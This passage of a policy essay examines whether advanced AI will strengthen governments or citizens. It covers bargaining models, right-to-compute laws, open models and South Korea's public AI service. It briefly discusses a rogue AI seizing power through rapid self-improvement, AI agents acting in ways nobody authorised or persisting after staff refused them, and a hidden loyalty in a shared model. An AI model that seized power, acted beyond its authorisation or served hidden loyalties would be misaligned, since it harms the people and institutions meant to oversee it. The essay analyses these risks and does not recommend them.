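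Another reply is that AI could make everyone so rich that bargaining power stopped mattering. *The Intelligence Curse* grants that abundance would reduce the harm, but points out that record wealth has not stopped countries from competing for power. People who receive a comfortable income as a favour also cannot defend it if the giver changes his mind.

### Avert, diffuse and democratise

Drago and Laine want to change these incentives instead of trusting governments to resist them. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI among ordinary people and democratise institutions.

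Preventing catastrophes matters in itself and because a disaster would give governments a reason to take AI away from everyone else. Companies that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences, cities would check wastewater for new pathogens, and AI would rewrite the ageing software that controls physical infrastructure. Drago and Laine want governments to fund this work as urgently as the United States funded covid vaccines.

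To spread AI widely, developers would first build tools that people direct instead of agents that replace them. Small businesses could adapt models to their local knowledge. Later, each person would have an agent that is trained closely on their judgement and earns income for them. The state would tax the owner's income rather than the agent's activity.

Democratising institutions includes speeding up courts, strengthening anti-corruption laws, using AI to help legislators understand what voters want, and creating public funds that pay citizens from shares in automated companies.

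In the bargaining model, diffusion can help citizens by giving workers tools that keep them hard to replace, which holds down the government's fallback, and by giving people AI they own, which raises citizens' own fallback. In the earlier example, if better tools kept enough people indispensable to hold the government's fallback at 40 instead of 70, citizens would receive 35 instead of 20.

The gain from such tools lasts only while people remain useful. In April 2025, Drago and Laine expected that to be the case for at least a few more years. They relied partly on measurements by the research organisation METR, which suggested that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That forecast assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every seven months, or about twelve times in all. Later measurements have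 shown faster growth. If the length doubled every four months, the same progress would take four years. Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to become reliable at vague tasks that depend on context.

People could still gain from owning AI agents after human work loses its value, but this depends on what connects an agent to its owner. If the agent relies on her taste and knowledge, the state still needs her. If it could earn just as much without her, only the law would direct the money to her, and a government could change the law. Drago and Laine's proposal to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards has the same weakness.

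### Why not one government project?

Some safety plans, such as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Project", would lock down the leading AI companies and put their work under national control. *The Intelligence Curse* rejects such plans because, once AI can replace human labour, whoever controls it controls economic production. A project that reached that point first would also control further technological progress, and people outside it would have little they could withhold as leverage.

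Drago and Laine doubt that a government would give such power back. They note that in Marxist-Leninist theory the dictatorship was supposed to wither away, but Stalin used it to build a stronger state. They also cite Robert Higgs, who argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments gain powers in emergencies and tend to keep them.

The Soviet example is weak evidence about democracies, where voters can demand those powers back. Britain and the United States dismantled many of their wartime economic controls after 1945. But both governments still needed willing workers and taxpayers, and a government with labour-replacing AI might not, so their record is only limited evidence that such a government would give up its powers.

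Supporters of a single project also argue that one careful developer is less likely to lose control of its AI than several in a race. Drago and Laine reply that a rogue AI would find it harder to seize power if everyone else had capable AI too. They concede that this argument fails if an AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, because then the only safe course would be to stop anyone from building it. MacAskill and Hadshar's case for a coalition of democracies also depends on very rapid self-improvement. People who expect slower progress therefore have less reason to accept a monopoly.

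### Orwell's rule about weapons

The idea that cheap technology protects ordinary people predates AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the novelist George Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades in the second. Orwell thought the American and French revolutions had been possible because people could make muskets almost anywhere. Rifles were more complex, but scores of countries could produce them and rebels could smuggle them easily.

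The atomic bomb, by contrast, required an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell feared that two or three super-states would agree never to use it on one another and instead threaten people who could not retaliate. But he qualified his rule by saying that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He thought a bomb as easy to make as an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have plunged the world into barbarism.

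Drago and Laine draw an ancient parallel from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron later armed whole armies of common men, and economic inequality fell. The parallel has limits, since Assyria and Rome built empires with iron-armed infantry. Cheap weapons probably helped ordinary soldiers most where rulers needed many soldiers, and a government with autonomous drones may need very few.

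AI does not fit neatly into either of Orwell's groups. Training a leading model is an industrial project, like building a battleship, but copying one costs almost nothing, and a file is easier to smuggle than a rifle. A small model can run on a home computer, while the largest need a data centre. A rebel with a rifle was roughly a match for a soldier with a rifle, but a citizen running one copy of a model may face a ministry running thousands. The ministry may also have a newer model, which would fail Orwell's condition that there be no "answer" to the weapon.

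His rule concerns fighting, but citizens would mostly use AI to earn a living, challenge official decisions and organise. For much of this, their AI only has to be good enough for the task, even if the government's is better. Drago and Laine think advanced AI naturally resembles coal or oil more than the computer, because it takes immense capital and a few organisations can profit from it without needing ordinary people. But they hope it can follow the path of the personal computer.

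### Will AI follow the personal computer?

In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines that served governments and big companies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that computers would have continued to concentrate power if the personal computer had not put them within ordinary people's reach. They hope AI chips will eventually become cheap enough for every home to have one.

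Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, draws on the same history in *All Watched Over* (2026), but notes that the California hobbyists of the 1970s succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI, by contrast, has become more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the leading systems occupy ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few organisations that can afford these systems will capture all the value they create.

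He does not conclude that governments and a few companies should hold all advanced AI. He argues that scaling explains how to make AI more intelligent, but that people and their legislators can still decide how much autonomy to trade for efficiency and safety. He thinks developers must design AI from the start to distribute power, because centralised methods may not lead to a decentralised future.

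Barak's objection is right about the strongest models, but older capabilities quickly become cheaper, as the estimates for national programmes showed. A citizen's home AI can therefore keep improving while remaining well behind a government's. Whether this gap matters depends on the task. If an AI helping a woman appeal against a benefits decision has found the right rule and evidence, a more capable AI at the ministry may barely reduce its usefulness to her. But in a cyberattack or a financial market, a slightly better system may win almost everything.

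*The Intelligence Curse* describes this as a question about returns to intelligence and says no general argument shows whether they rise or fall. The personal-computer analogy is strongest where returns fall quickly.

Data centres also have a cost advantage. A provider can combine requests from many users and keep its chips busy, while a chip in someone's home may sit idle for most of the day. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both renting and owning AI, so many people will still find it cheaper to rent.

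Owning a computer has not always kept its owner in control. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) describes how hobbyists built alternatives to IBM's mainframes, communities ran their own bulletin boards and people expected the open internet to make them independent, but large companies regained control each time. Someone who owns her laptop may still depend on a few platforms for almost everything she does with it. Kapoor and colleagues see some hope because avoiding that control used to require technical skill, and an AI agent might now do the technical work for anyone.

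### Agents that work for their users

We can judge whether a proposal improves a citizen's fallback or only gives her a cheaper service by asking what she would keep if her government, or a supplier under its influence, stopped cooperating. A free hosted tutor could transform her education, but if she lost access to it, she would keep only what she had already learned.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents" from "agent advocates". A platform agent serves the company that supplies it. If asked to find shoes, it might favour the company's own products or those of its advertisers. After years of learning its user's habits, it would be hard to replace. An agent advocate would act only for its user, as a lawyer should act for a client. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, gather information from different platforms and help the user move between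 them. It could also help organise users for collective action.

This design proposal is meant to limit the power of technology companies, but much of it depends on governments. Kapoor and colleagues expect the most effective agents to remain too demanding to run on home devices for some time. They therefore want democracies to support public AI models and affordable computing power, stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and make personal data portable. They also propose credentials that trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, and clearinghouses that check dealings between agents for fraud and collusion. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

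An AI advocate on the user's own machine would give her a better fallback if it worked well without outside services. An advocate on publicly owned computers would still be useful, but the government could withdraw it during a dispute. Credentials for AI agents also carry a risk, because an authority that can exclude a fraudster's agent could exclude a dissident's.

### Open models and computing power

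Agent advocates need models that a company cannot suddenly redirect or withdraw, so Kapoor and colleagues prefer open weights to hosted models. A person who has downloaded the weights and owns suitable hardware can keep running the model, but only the version she downloaded.

People who never download an open model may still benefit, because competition from open models lowers prices. *The Intelligence Curse* considers an AI system that can do a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company could save money by replacing an employee with it, but few individuals could afford it. An open alternative would make that gap less likely to last, though people who only rent the cheaper service would gain little independence.

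The supply of open models is still precarious. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues found the supply healthier than ever, but noted that access to the strongest open models depended on a few American executives and, for Chinese models, ultimately on the Communist Party. In July 2026 *All Watched Over* warned that the United States had fallen behind in open models and that closed models faced growing restrictions.

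Drago and Laine see distributed training as another possible source of AI capability for individuals. Groups pool scattered machines to train their own model, as the company Prime Intellect does, which could make citizens less dependent on large developers. Drago and Laine also favour confidential computing, which lets customers verify that a data centre is keeping their work private, though the data centre can still close their accounts.

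Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered a different vision of personal AI in a July 2025 letter. He promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals instead of centrally automating all valuable work. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta can change or withdraw an assistant that runs on its own servers, but a user who can download a capable version and run it without Meta would still have that version to fall back on.

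A compute entitlement would give each person a right to some computing power. In a 2024 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated "universal basic compute", under which everyone would receive a slice of a future model's capacity to use, sell or donate as they chose. He did not set out a detailed plan. Selling a slice would bring in valuable income that people could save, but the slice itself would last only as long as the company or government running the machines honoured the claim. A chip in the home would be harder to take away, but it would be less powerful, would become outdated and would still need electricity.

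### Defence without a monopoly

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting one authority in charge, an approach known as d/acc. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, draws much of its plan for averting catastrophe from d/acc. It describes several imperfect layers of protection, such as secure software, air disinfection and faster vaccine distribution, so that one layer may stop a threat that gets past another.

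Buterin proposes a direction for research and investment that would benefit citizens in different ways. A secure phone improves its owner's fallback because it limits what a hostile government can learn about her, and therefore what it can threaten. Wastewater monitoring protects her only while a public body operates it. Some of the measures that Drago and Laine add, such as tracking purchases of dangerous biological materials, increase official oversight. The largest benefit to citizens' bargaining power may be indirect, because governments have a weaker case for restricting AI to themselves if society can withstand its misuse.

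### Right-to-compute laws

Several American states have considered laws that protect private computing from government restriction. Montana passed the first in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government action that restricts lawful private ownership or use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. A state agency that wanted to stop residents from running open-weight models at home would have to show why no milder measure would work.

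Montana's law protects the computing resources people already have as a fallback, but it does not provide anyone with a chip or a model. It therefore offers most to those who already own the most computing power. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) covers hardware, software, networks and almost anything else used for computation, but its definition of government includes only state and local bodies, so Congress could still restrict a model and a private company could still close an account.

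Supporters and critics of right-to-compute laws disagree about whom the laws are for. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which supports them, describes access to computing as an extension of existing rights and says the government should have to justify restrictions. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the Montana bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, offers a template called the *Right to Compute Act*. Gizmodo's critical report, *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket*, says the laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies are racing to build data centres. Montana's text does let governments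 act against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres.

The idea has made uneven progress elsewhere. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026), and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). A similar bill in Ohio is still in its first House committee (Ohio Legislature, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*). The chairman of Ohio's House technology committee has since said that none of the eight AI bills before it is ready for a vote (WOWO, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*), though it is unclear from the article whether this bill is one of them. South Carolina's bill went to committee early in 2026, and a measure in Idaho failed in committee.

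A later legislature can repeal such a law by an ordinary vote. Some New Hampshire legislators have sought firmer protection through a state constitutional amendment, the Mackinac Center reports.

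## The case for strengthening governments and citizens together

A person who runs AI at home under a right-to-compute law still needs courts to enforce that law and police to stop criminals from attacking her computer. Some writers therefore reject the choice between giving AI to governments and giving it to citizens. They argue that people stay free only where the state is strong enough to protect them and citizens are organised enough to control the state.

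### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty survives where the state and society are roughly equal in power. Society's power is people's ability to organise, protest and hold officials to account. A state far stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler, while a far weaker one is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. On a graph of the state's power against society's, liberty occupies the narrow strip between these two, which gives the book its title. Staying there takes constant effort because both sides keep trying to gain power, and people have to become better at controlling the state as its abilities grow.

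Weakening a government doesn't necessarily free its people. Samuel Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Switzerland's 26 cantons have wide powers, and the country regularly ranks near the top of international freedom indexes. Power in Afghanistan is also dispersed, but among clans and armed groups that the central state has never controlled, and the Taliban gained support partly by offering order.

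New technology can upset the balance of power between governments and citizens. Industrial work brought many people together in factories and cities, where they could organise mass movements. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes how democracies responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. The state grew to run pensions, and workers gained power through their unions. This is probably the best precedent for strengthening both together, though workers had bargaining power because employers and governments needed them.

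In the bargaining model, strengthening the state and its citizens equally weakens their reason to cooperate unless AI also makes them more useful to each other. Suppose AI raises each side's fallback from 10 to 40 while cooperation is still worth 100 in total. Each side still receives 50, but together they would now lose only 20 if cooperation broke down, instead of 80, so each has much less reason to keep cooperating. If AI also raised the total value of cooperation to 200, each side would receive 100, and together they would lose 120 in a breakdown.

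### A despotic state or an absent one

Bullock and colleagues apply the idea of the corridor to AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They think such AI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

The path to despotism begins with legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how well officials can see and measure what people do. In a city with thousands of cameras, staff now review the recordings, usually after someone reports a crime. An AI system could watch every camera all the time, which would make it easy to punish every minor offence, including many that police now ignore.

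Self-driving cars have already shown how AI can lead to stricter enforcement of the law. Tesla trained its driving software on human drivers, who often roll slowly through stop signs when the junction is empty. This is illegal, but police rarely penalize it. Once software was doing it, the American road-safety regulator could see every instance in the code, and in 2022 Tesla had to recall the feature. Bullock and colleagues say that one benefit of stricter enforcement is that it exposes bad laws, which people tolerate only while they are not fully enforced. But a government under no pressure to repeal those laws could use them against anyone it chose.

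AI could instead weaken the state if people and companies use it to become harder to govern. A firm's agents could build a financial structure too complex for any tax inspector to follow, or create convincing false identities. Even honest claims and appeals could overwhelm an office designed for human applicants if millions of agents sent them at once. Organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents might also provide services faster than the state, and people might then see little reason to obey or fund it.

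Citizens don't gain bargaining power when their government is too weak to keep its promises. A ministry that cannot collect taxes may promise clean water to everyone who protests, but it cannot provide it. In the model, the value of cooperation falls sharply. If it fell from 100 to 40 and both fallbacks stayed at 10, citizens would receive 20 instead of 50, even though the government had gained no bargaining power over them.

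To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight of government AI and rules that adapt as the technology changes. They also want tools that reveal only what an official needs to know. For example, a benefits office might confirm that an applicant's income is below the limit without seeing her bank statements. But they would let the authorities override this privacy in defined circumstances, so the protection would depend on who defines those circumstances.

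The corridor is a picture with no agreed scale, so a government can't use it to judge whether a new camera network is safe if it also buys every citizen an AI assistant. "Society" is also too broad a category. A telecoms company, a criminal gang and a tenants' association are all outside the state, and AI that strengthens the first two may leave the tenants weaker relative to everyone else.

### Whether AI spreads faster outside government

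Two years before that paper, Hammond argued in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the absent state was the more likely result in liberal countries. He expected AI to spread much faster through private companies than through government. Constitutions also place limits on officials that don't apply to companies. Even if AI made lie detection almost perfect, American police couldn't force a suspect to submit to it, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from incriminating themselves. The law also bans compulsory lie detector tests at work, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of an employee's face, and she might never find out.

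A study that Bullock and colleagues cite supports the claim that governments are slow. A tax department adopted a system to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms the system had flagged did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. But the US federal government had already listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023.

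The historical evidence doesn't clearly support Hammond either. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow by letting politicians monitor distant officials. AI could do the same for a modern government, and Hammond leaves open whether it will enlarge or shrink the bureaucracy.

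A government may also adopt AI faster in its security service than in its courts and benefits office, which could leave citizens with a state that watches them closely but serves them badly. Hammond expects governments that feel threatened by AI to be tempted by totalitarian controls, so a state could pass from weakness to despotism without spending long in the corridor between them. People who distrust government therefore have a reason to want its courts and public services to have good AI.

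### A balance of power

Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in a personal capacity, draws a similar view from the founders of the United States. They borrowed their imagery from Newton's physics, in which the sun, planets and moons of a solar system differ greatly in mass but hold one another in place. The founders likewise accepted some concentrations of power and tried to set each against the others. Ball wants a similar balance for AI, in which no person or small group can dominate everyone else. He distinguishes this from the greatest possible decentralisation.

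He considers power out of balance if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, or if individuals lack broad access to AI and control over it. He adds that decentralisation would not solve every problem, because AI agents can act in ways nobody authorised.

Ball offers six principles as a starting point. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth, and should answer for any misuse. A small class of serious risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow as possible. The law should favour individuals and small organisations over central power wherever it can. Human institutions should continue to direct world affairs, though they may change a great deal. The sixth principle is that people should remain free to use AI anonymously in many settings, but high-stakes AI actions that affect bystanders' safety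 or property must be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

Ball admits that these principles are in some tension and leaves balancing them to later work. The last one shows how hard that may be. Suppose a woman uses an AI agent to publish leaked documents about police misconduct. She needs to be anonymous, but the police may claim that the documents endanger informants, which would make publication a high-stakes action and let them trace her. Her anonymity is worthless if the police decide what counts as high-stakes, but if nobody can ever trace an agent, someone who uses one to empty pensioners' bank accounts also escapes. The principle works only if a body independent of the police can judge the claim quickly and well.

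Ball also does not say in his essay whether the balance he describes requires people to have their own copy of a model, or whether hosted access, which his employer sells, would be enough.

### AI for legislatures and courts

One way to create that independent body is to give legislatures and courts AI equal to the executive's. At present, a judge can ask an official to explain a decision, and a parliamentary committee can read a ministry's files. Neither could keep up with a ministry whose AI made a million decisions a day. "Equal" could mean the same model, the same amount of computing power, or both, and which is right depends on the work.

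A court or legislature can routinely check a ministry's AI with far less computing power than the ministry uses. Suppose the ministry's AI decides a million benefit claims a day and wrongly refuses one in 10,000 because the applicants have criticised the government. An auditor's AI that checks 10,000 random decisions a day has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such case on the first day, provided it can recognise the abuse. After ten days it is almost certain to have found one. Even if each check takes ten times as much computing as the original decision, the auditor needs only a tenth of the ministry's capacity.

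Random checks are of little use when the government targets a single opponent. If hers is the only one affected among that day's million claims, the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The opponent has to notice that something is wrong, collect the evidence and bring the case herself. A personal agent could help her, but she also needs a court that can test the ministry's explanation. Citizens' AI and the court's AI are more useful together than either is alone, which is the best argument for strengthening both.

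The quality of the model matters more when the executive is trying to deceive. A ministry with a newer model might write a surveillance bill whose dangerous effects an older model would miss, or invent evidence that the court's AI could not recognise as false. To detect such deception, legislatures and courts need the same model as the ministry, released to them on the same day and with the same permissions. They also need access to the ministry's data, since no model can assess records it doesn't receive.

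Legislatures and courts would also have to control their own machines. A ministry that hosted a court's AI could read draft judgments or cut the court off in the middle of a case. Buying from the same company as the executive would be less dangerous, but a fault or hidden loyalty in the shared model would affect both the court and the executive. A court could reduce that risk by running some cases through a second supplier's model.

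An AI system may also act faster than courts can review its decisions. It could carry out 50,000 deportation orders before a judge has heard the first appeal. To be an effective check, the court would need the power to suspend a whole class of automated decisions while it investigated.

AI for legislatures and courts can improve restraints on government that already work, but it's unlikely to create them where they don't exist. When the governing party also controls the legislature, its leaders may choose not to use the AI tools, so opposition members and committees would need their own access. A court that uses AI to prove an abuse still relies on officials to obey its judgment.

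### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea is making the largest attempt to give citizens AI through their government. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the science ministry opened bidding in July 2026 for a free chatbot and public-service agent without usage limits, under a programme that runs through 2030. Six groups applied. In August the ministry chose three, led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, did not take part, reportedly because it expected too small a return.

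Korean models must provide at least half of each of the three services. SK Telecom, for instance, mainly uses its own 688-billion-parameter model, A.X K2, alongside models from other Korean developers. Residents will be able to call or text SK Telecom's service, which may suit older people who avoid apps. KT's will be available on a web portal, on shopping and property sites, and on television. Kakao's will work inside the messaging app that most of the country already uses.

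The government is supplying 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 2026. Nam describes this as the combined total, whereas 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*, reports 512 for each group. The government plans to spend another 250 billion won (about $184 million) from 2027, partly to secure about 2,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* (2026). This planned spending is about $3.50 per resident, less than a fifth of the price of a month of ChatGPT Plus.

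| Government chips | People sharing them | People per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 512 in total | 52 million residents | about 102,000 |
| 512 for each group | 52 million residents | about 34,000 |
| About 2,000, as planned | 52 million residents | about 26,000 |
| 512 in total | 5 million monthly users, the developers' target | about 9,800 |

These ratios don't show how well the chatbot will work, because one chip can serve many people at once and most users will be idle at any moment. The table also leaves out the companies' own machines, but it shows that the promise of unlimited use depends heavily on them. Splitting the 512 chips evenly would give each group about 170. At one byte per parameter, A.X K2 needs at least four B200s just to fit in memory, so SK Telecom's share could run at most about 42 copies.

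The government intends the services to become personal agents that fill in applications, make bookings and pay bills, and its long-term aim is an agent for every citizen. In early December 2026 the companies were making final checks before a launch planned for 15 December. OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로"... 15일 출시* reports that the programme will connect 31 public services in 2026 and 15 more in 2027, and that the finished version is expected at the end of 2027. The first group includes tax advice, about 100 kinds of official certificate, and tools that predict where missing people might be and identify children at risk. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the chatbots have reached 90 per cent of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions.

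### Who pays, and with what data

The government hopes the companies will eventually support the services themselves. According to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, its science ministry said they might earn money by, for example, using data from people's prompts. A person asking for help with a benefit claim may describe her illness, debts and family. John Park of the AI company AGI, Inc. told TechRadar that such information should stay separate from advertising and model training, and that people should not have to agree to other uses of it to get an essential service.

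On 26 November, shortly before launch, *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026), an article in a Korean financial newspaper, reported that a government agency was still discussing privacy protection and safeguards with the three groups. SK Telecom plans to issue 83 kinds of certificate through an identity-verification service and to offer medical information based on health records. The services will also detect users' locations, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. Each feature is useful, but together they could let whoever holds the records see where a named person was and what she was worried about.

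At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, President Lee Jae Myung proposed paying a "data dividend" to people who use the services heavily, arguing that their data improves the AI. He also opposed simply making the services free and suggested coupons instead, so that the companies would compete for users. Bae said the next day that residents would still pay nothing and that the government would consider the dividend later, as 세계일보's *대국민 AI 서비스 명칭 ‘모두의 AI’로 통합* reports.

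Coupons and data dividends would affect citizens' leverage differently. A coupon would let a dissatisfied user move public money from SK Telecom to Kakao, which would give her some power over the companies but none over the ministry that issues the coupons. A data dividend would pay users for data the programme needs. One person refusing to share her records would have little effect, but an association representing a million users might be able to bargain over how companies and officials used the data. The dividend could also weaken citizens' position, because the poorest would have the strongest reason to give up their privacy.

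Lee also asked why people would switch from services they already found more convenient. Citizens' leverage over AI for All comes mostly from their ability to use these alternatives. ChatGPT has an estimated 23 million monthly users in South Korea, and as long as it remains available, the government has to make its own services good enough to attract them.

### The train ticket problem

One of those alternatives is Pickle, an AI agent from a Korean-founded start-up in Silicon Valley. It books restaurants and transport and phones call centres for its users. It gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days. But Korea's national railway blocked it, citing fairness and reliability in ticket booking, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). Pickle's connection to Kakao's messaging app lasted one day. The three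 mobile carriers have also stopped AI agents from making inquiries for customers, over concerns about identity and personal data.

These organisations had some reason for caution. AI agents had disrupted the national health insurer's customer service by repeatedly asking for general information, even after staff told them that only the person concerned could have a consultation. Yet on 2 December the railway signed an agreement to let the three government-backed services book tickets. All three carriers also belong to AI for All, two as leaders and the third, LG Uplus, as a member of Kakao's group.

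There is no evidence that anyone blocked Pickle to protect the official services. But a resident who chooses an independent agent may now find that it cannot buy a train ticket, while an agent from the government's programme can. A capable agent adds little to her fallback if the organisations she deals with will not accept it. A government that wanted to strengthen citizens could publish security rules for agents and require public bodies to accept any agent that met them, whoever built it.

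### Subscriptions, public services and public models

In Malta, residents who complete a course on AI receive a year of ChatGPT Plus. They get a strong general-purpose model without waiting for their government to build one, and they can use it to start a business or write a complaint about a minister. But OpenAI runs the model, and after twelve months residents must pay or go back to a weaker free version.

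Other governments offer AI only for dealing with the government itself. TechRadar cites Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about official information, and a Singaporean system that more than 60 public bodies use. The article argues that such services are a better use of public money, because commercial chatbots improve too quickly for taxpayers to fund a rival. That may be right about cost, but a general chatbot does more for citizens' bargaining power, because they can use it for work that the government didn't choose and might not like.

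A publicly funded open model offers more independence. Such models are one form of public AI, which is AI that public institutions build or fund for general use. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights for two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and detailed documentation of the training data. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the smaller version takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The larger takes up about 35 gigabytes and needs a powerful home computer.

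A Swiss resident can keep her copy of Apertus whatever the government later decides, and because the training methods are public, a university or company in another country could build a successor. But Apertus is less capable than much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. No state maintains a downloaded copy or connects it to a benefits office, either. Publishing the weights of the largest Korean models would not give most people the same independence, because A.X K2 would fill at least 344 gigabytes even after the same compression.

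### A benefit or a source of leverage

The bargaining model can separate the value of such a programme from the leverage it gives citizens. Suppose state-provided AI is worth 20 points to citizens but would disappear in a serious dispute with the government. The AI raises the value of cooperation from 100 to 120 but leaves the citizens' fallback at 10, so they receive 60 instead of 50. If they could keep the AI during the dispute, they would receive 70, as they did when a foreign fund paid them directly. Now suppose that reliance on the free service has driven independent agents out of business, lowering the citizens' fallback from 10 to 5. They would then receive 57.5, which is still more than the 50 they would receive without the AI, but their fallback would be worse than before the programme began.

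On this measure, AI for All and Malta's subscriptions mainly provide a benefit. They could still help people in everyday disputes with the government. An assistant that finds an unclaimed benefit or explains how to appeal reduces the advantage that officials gain from complicated rules. If tens of millions of people come to rely on the service, a government would also lose many votes by abolishing it. But it could quietly restrict one critic's account, or change what the assistant tells everyone about strikes, without losing many votes.

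A government could keep the benefits of a hosted service while reducing this dependence. It could let residents spend their allowance with any qualified supplier, including a foreign one, and take their records with them when they switch. It could also fund a smaller open model that people can download as a backup, and let an independent court decide whether an account can be suspended. South Korea's three competing services and Lee's coupon proposal are small steps in this direction, but all three suppliers are government contractors, so the government can still influence whichever one a resident chooses.

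## Whether a government with advanced AI still needs its citizens

A government that can influence every supplier of its citizens' AI may still treat its citizens well because it wants their votes, taxes and work. Writers disagree about how much of that incentive would remain if most of the government's revenue came from AI, and AI also ran its offices and armed its police. Some think governments serve their citizens mainly because they depend on them. Others expect elections, courts and officials' habit of obeying the law to last even if governments no longer depend on their citizens.

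Pensioners are a good example for the second view. They supply little labour and no soldiers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger voters expect to grow old. But those democracies still depend on workers, who have parents and will retire themselves. One group can do well without being needed, but it doesn't follow that everyone could.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

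Kulveit and colleagues examine what citizens contribute to a state's revenue, security forces and legal system, and how AI might replace each contribution.

Workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers receive 60, owners receive 40, and the government taxes both at 25 per cent, raising 25. If half the workers stopped working, the government would lose at least 7.5, or 30 per cent of its revenue, and more if their employers also lost profits. If AI had cut the workers' share to 10, the machines would keep running during the same strike, and the government would lose 1.25, or 5 per cent.

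Soldiers and police can mutiny, so rulers have had reason not to mistreat the groups they come from. Autonomous weapons would weaken that restraint. AI surveillance could also stop protests before they grew, a concern Drago and Laine share.

The legal argument is more speculative. If AI drafts and interprets most legislation, the law could become too complicated for people to use without AI. Citizens would still have legal rights, but they would struggle to tell when an official had violated them.

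This could happen without any leader wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states are doing so and because AI administrators would be cheaper and more consistent. An AI official that stays under control also won't take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. Voters might welcome the change, since it could bring less crime and better public services while elections continued as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome, in which people live well but have little say, "relative disempowerment". In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance.

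This argument assumes that AI will do most work, including most supervision of other AI, better or more cheaply than people, and that the state will capture the resulting income. It also assumes that governments became responsive because they depended on their citizens, which historians and political scientists still debate. Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), for example, argues that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach obedience. On this account, rulers built schools as much because they feared their people as because they needed them. Such fear is still a kind of dependence, but AI policing might end it well before AI replaced most workers.

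### An economist's version

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, focuses more on elites. He argues that owners of capital and workers have needed each other throughout history, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this mutual dependence. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this scenario as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention.

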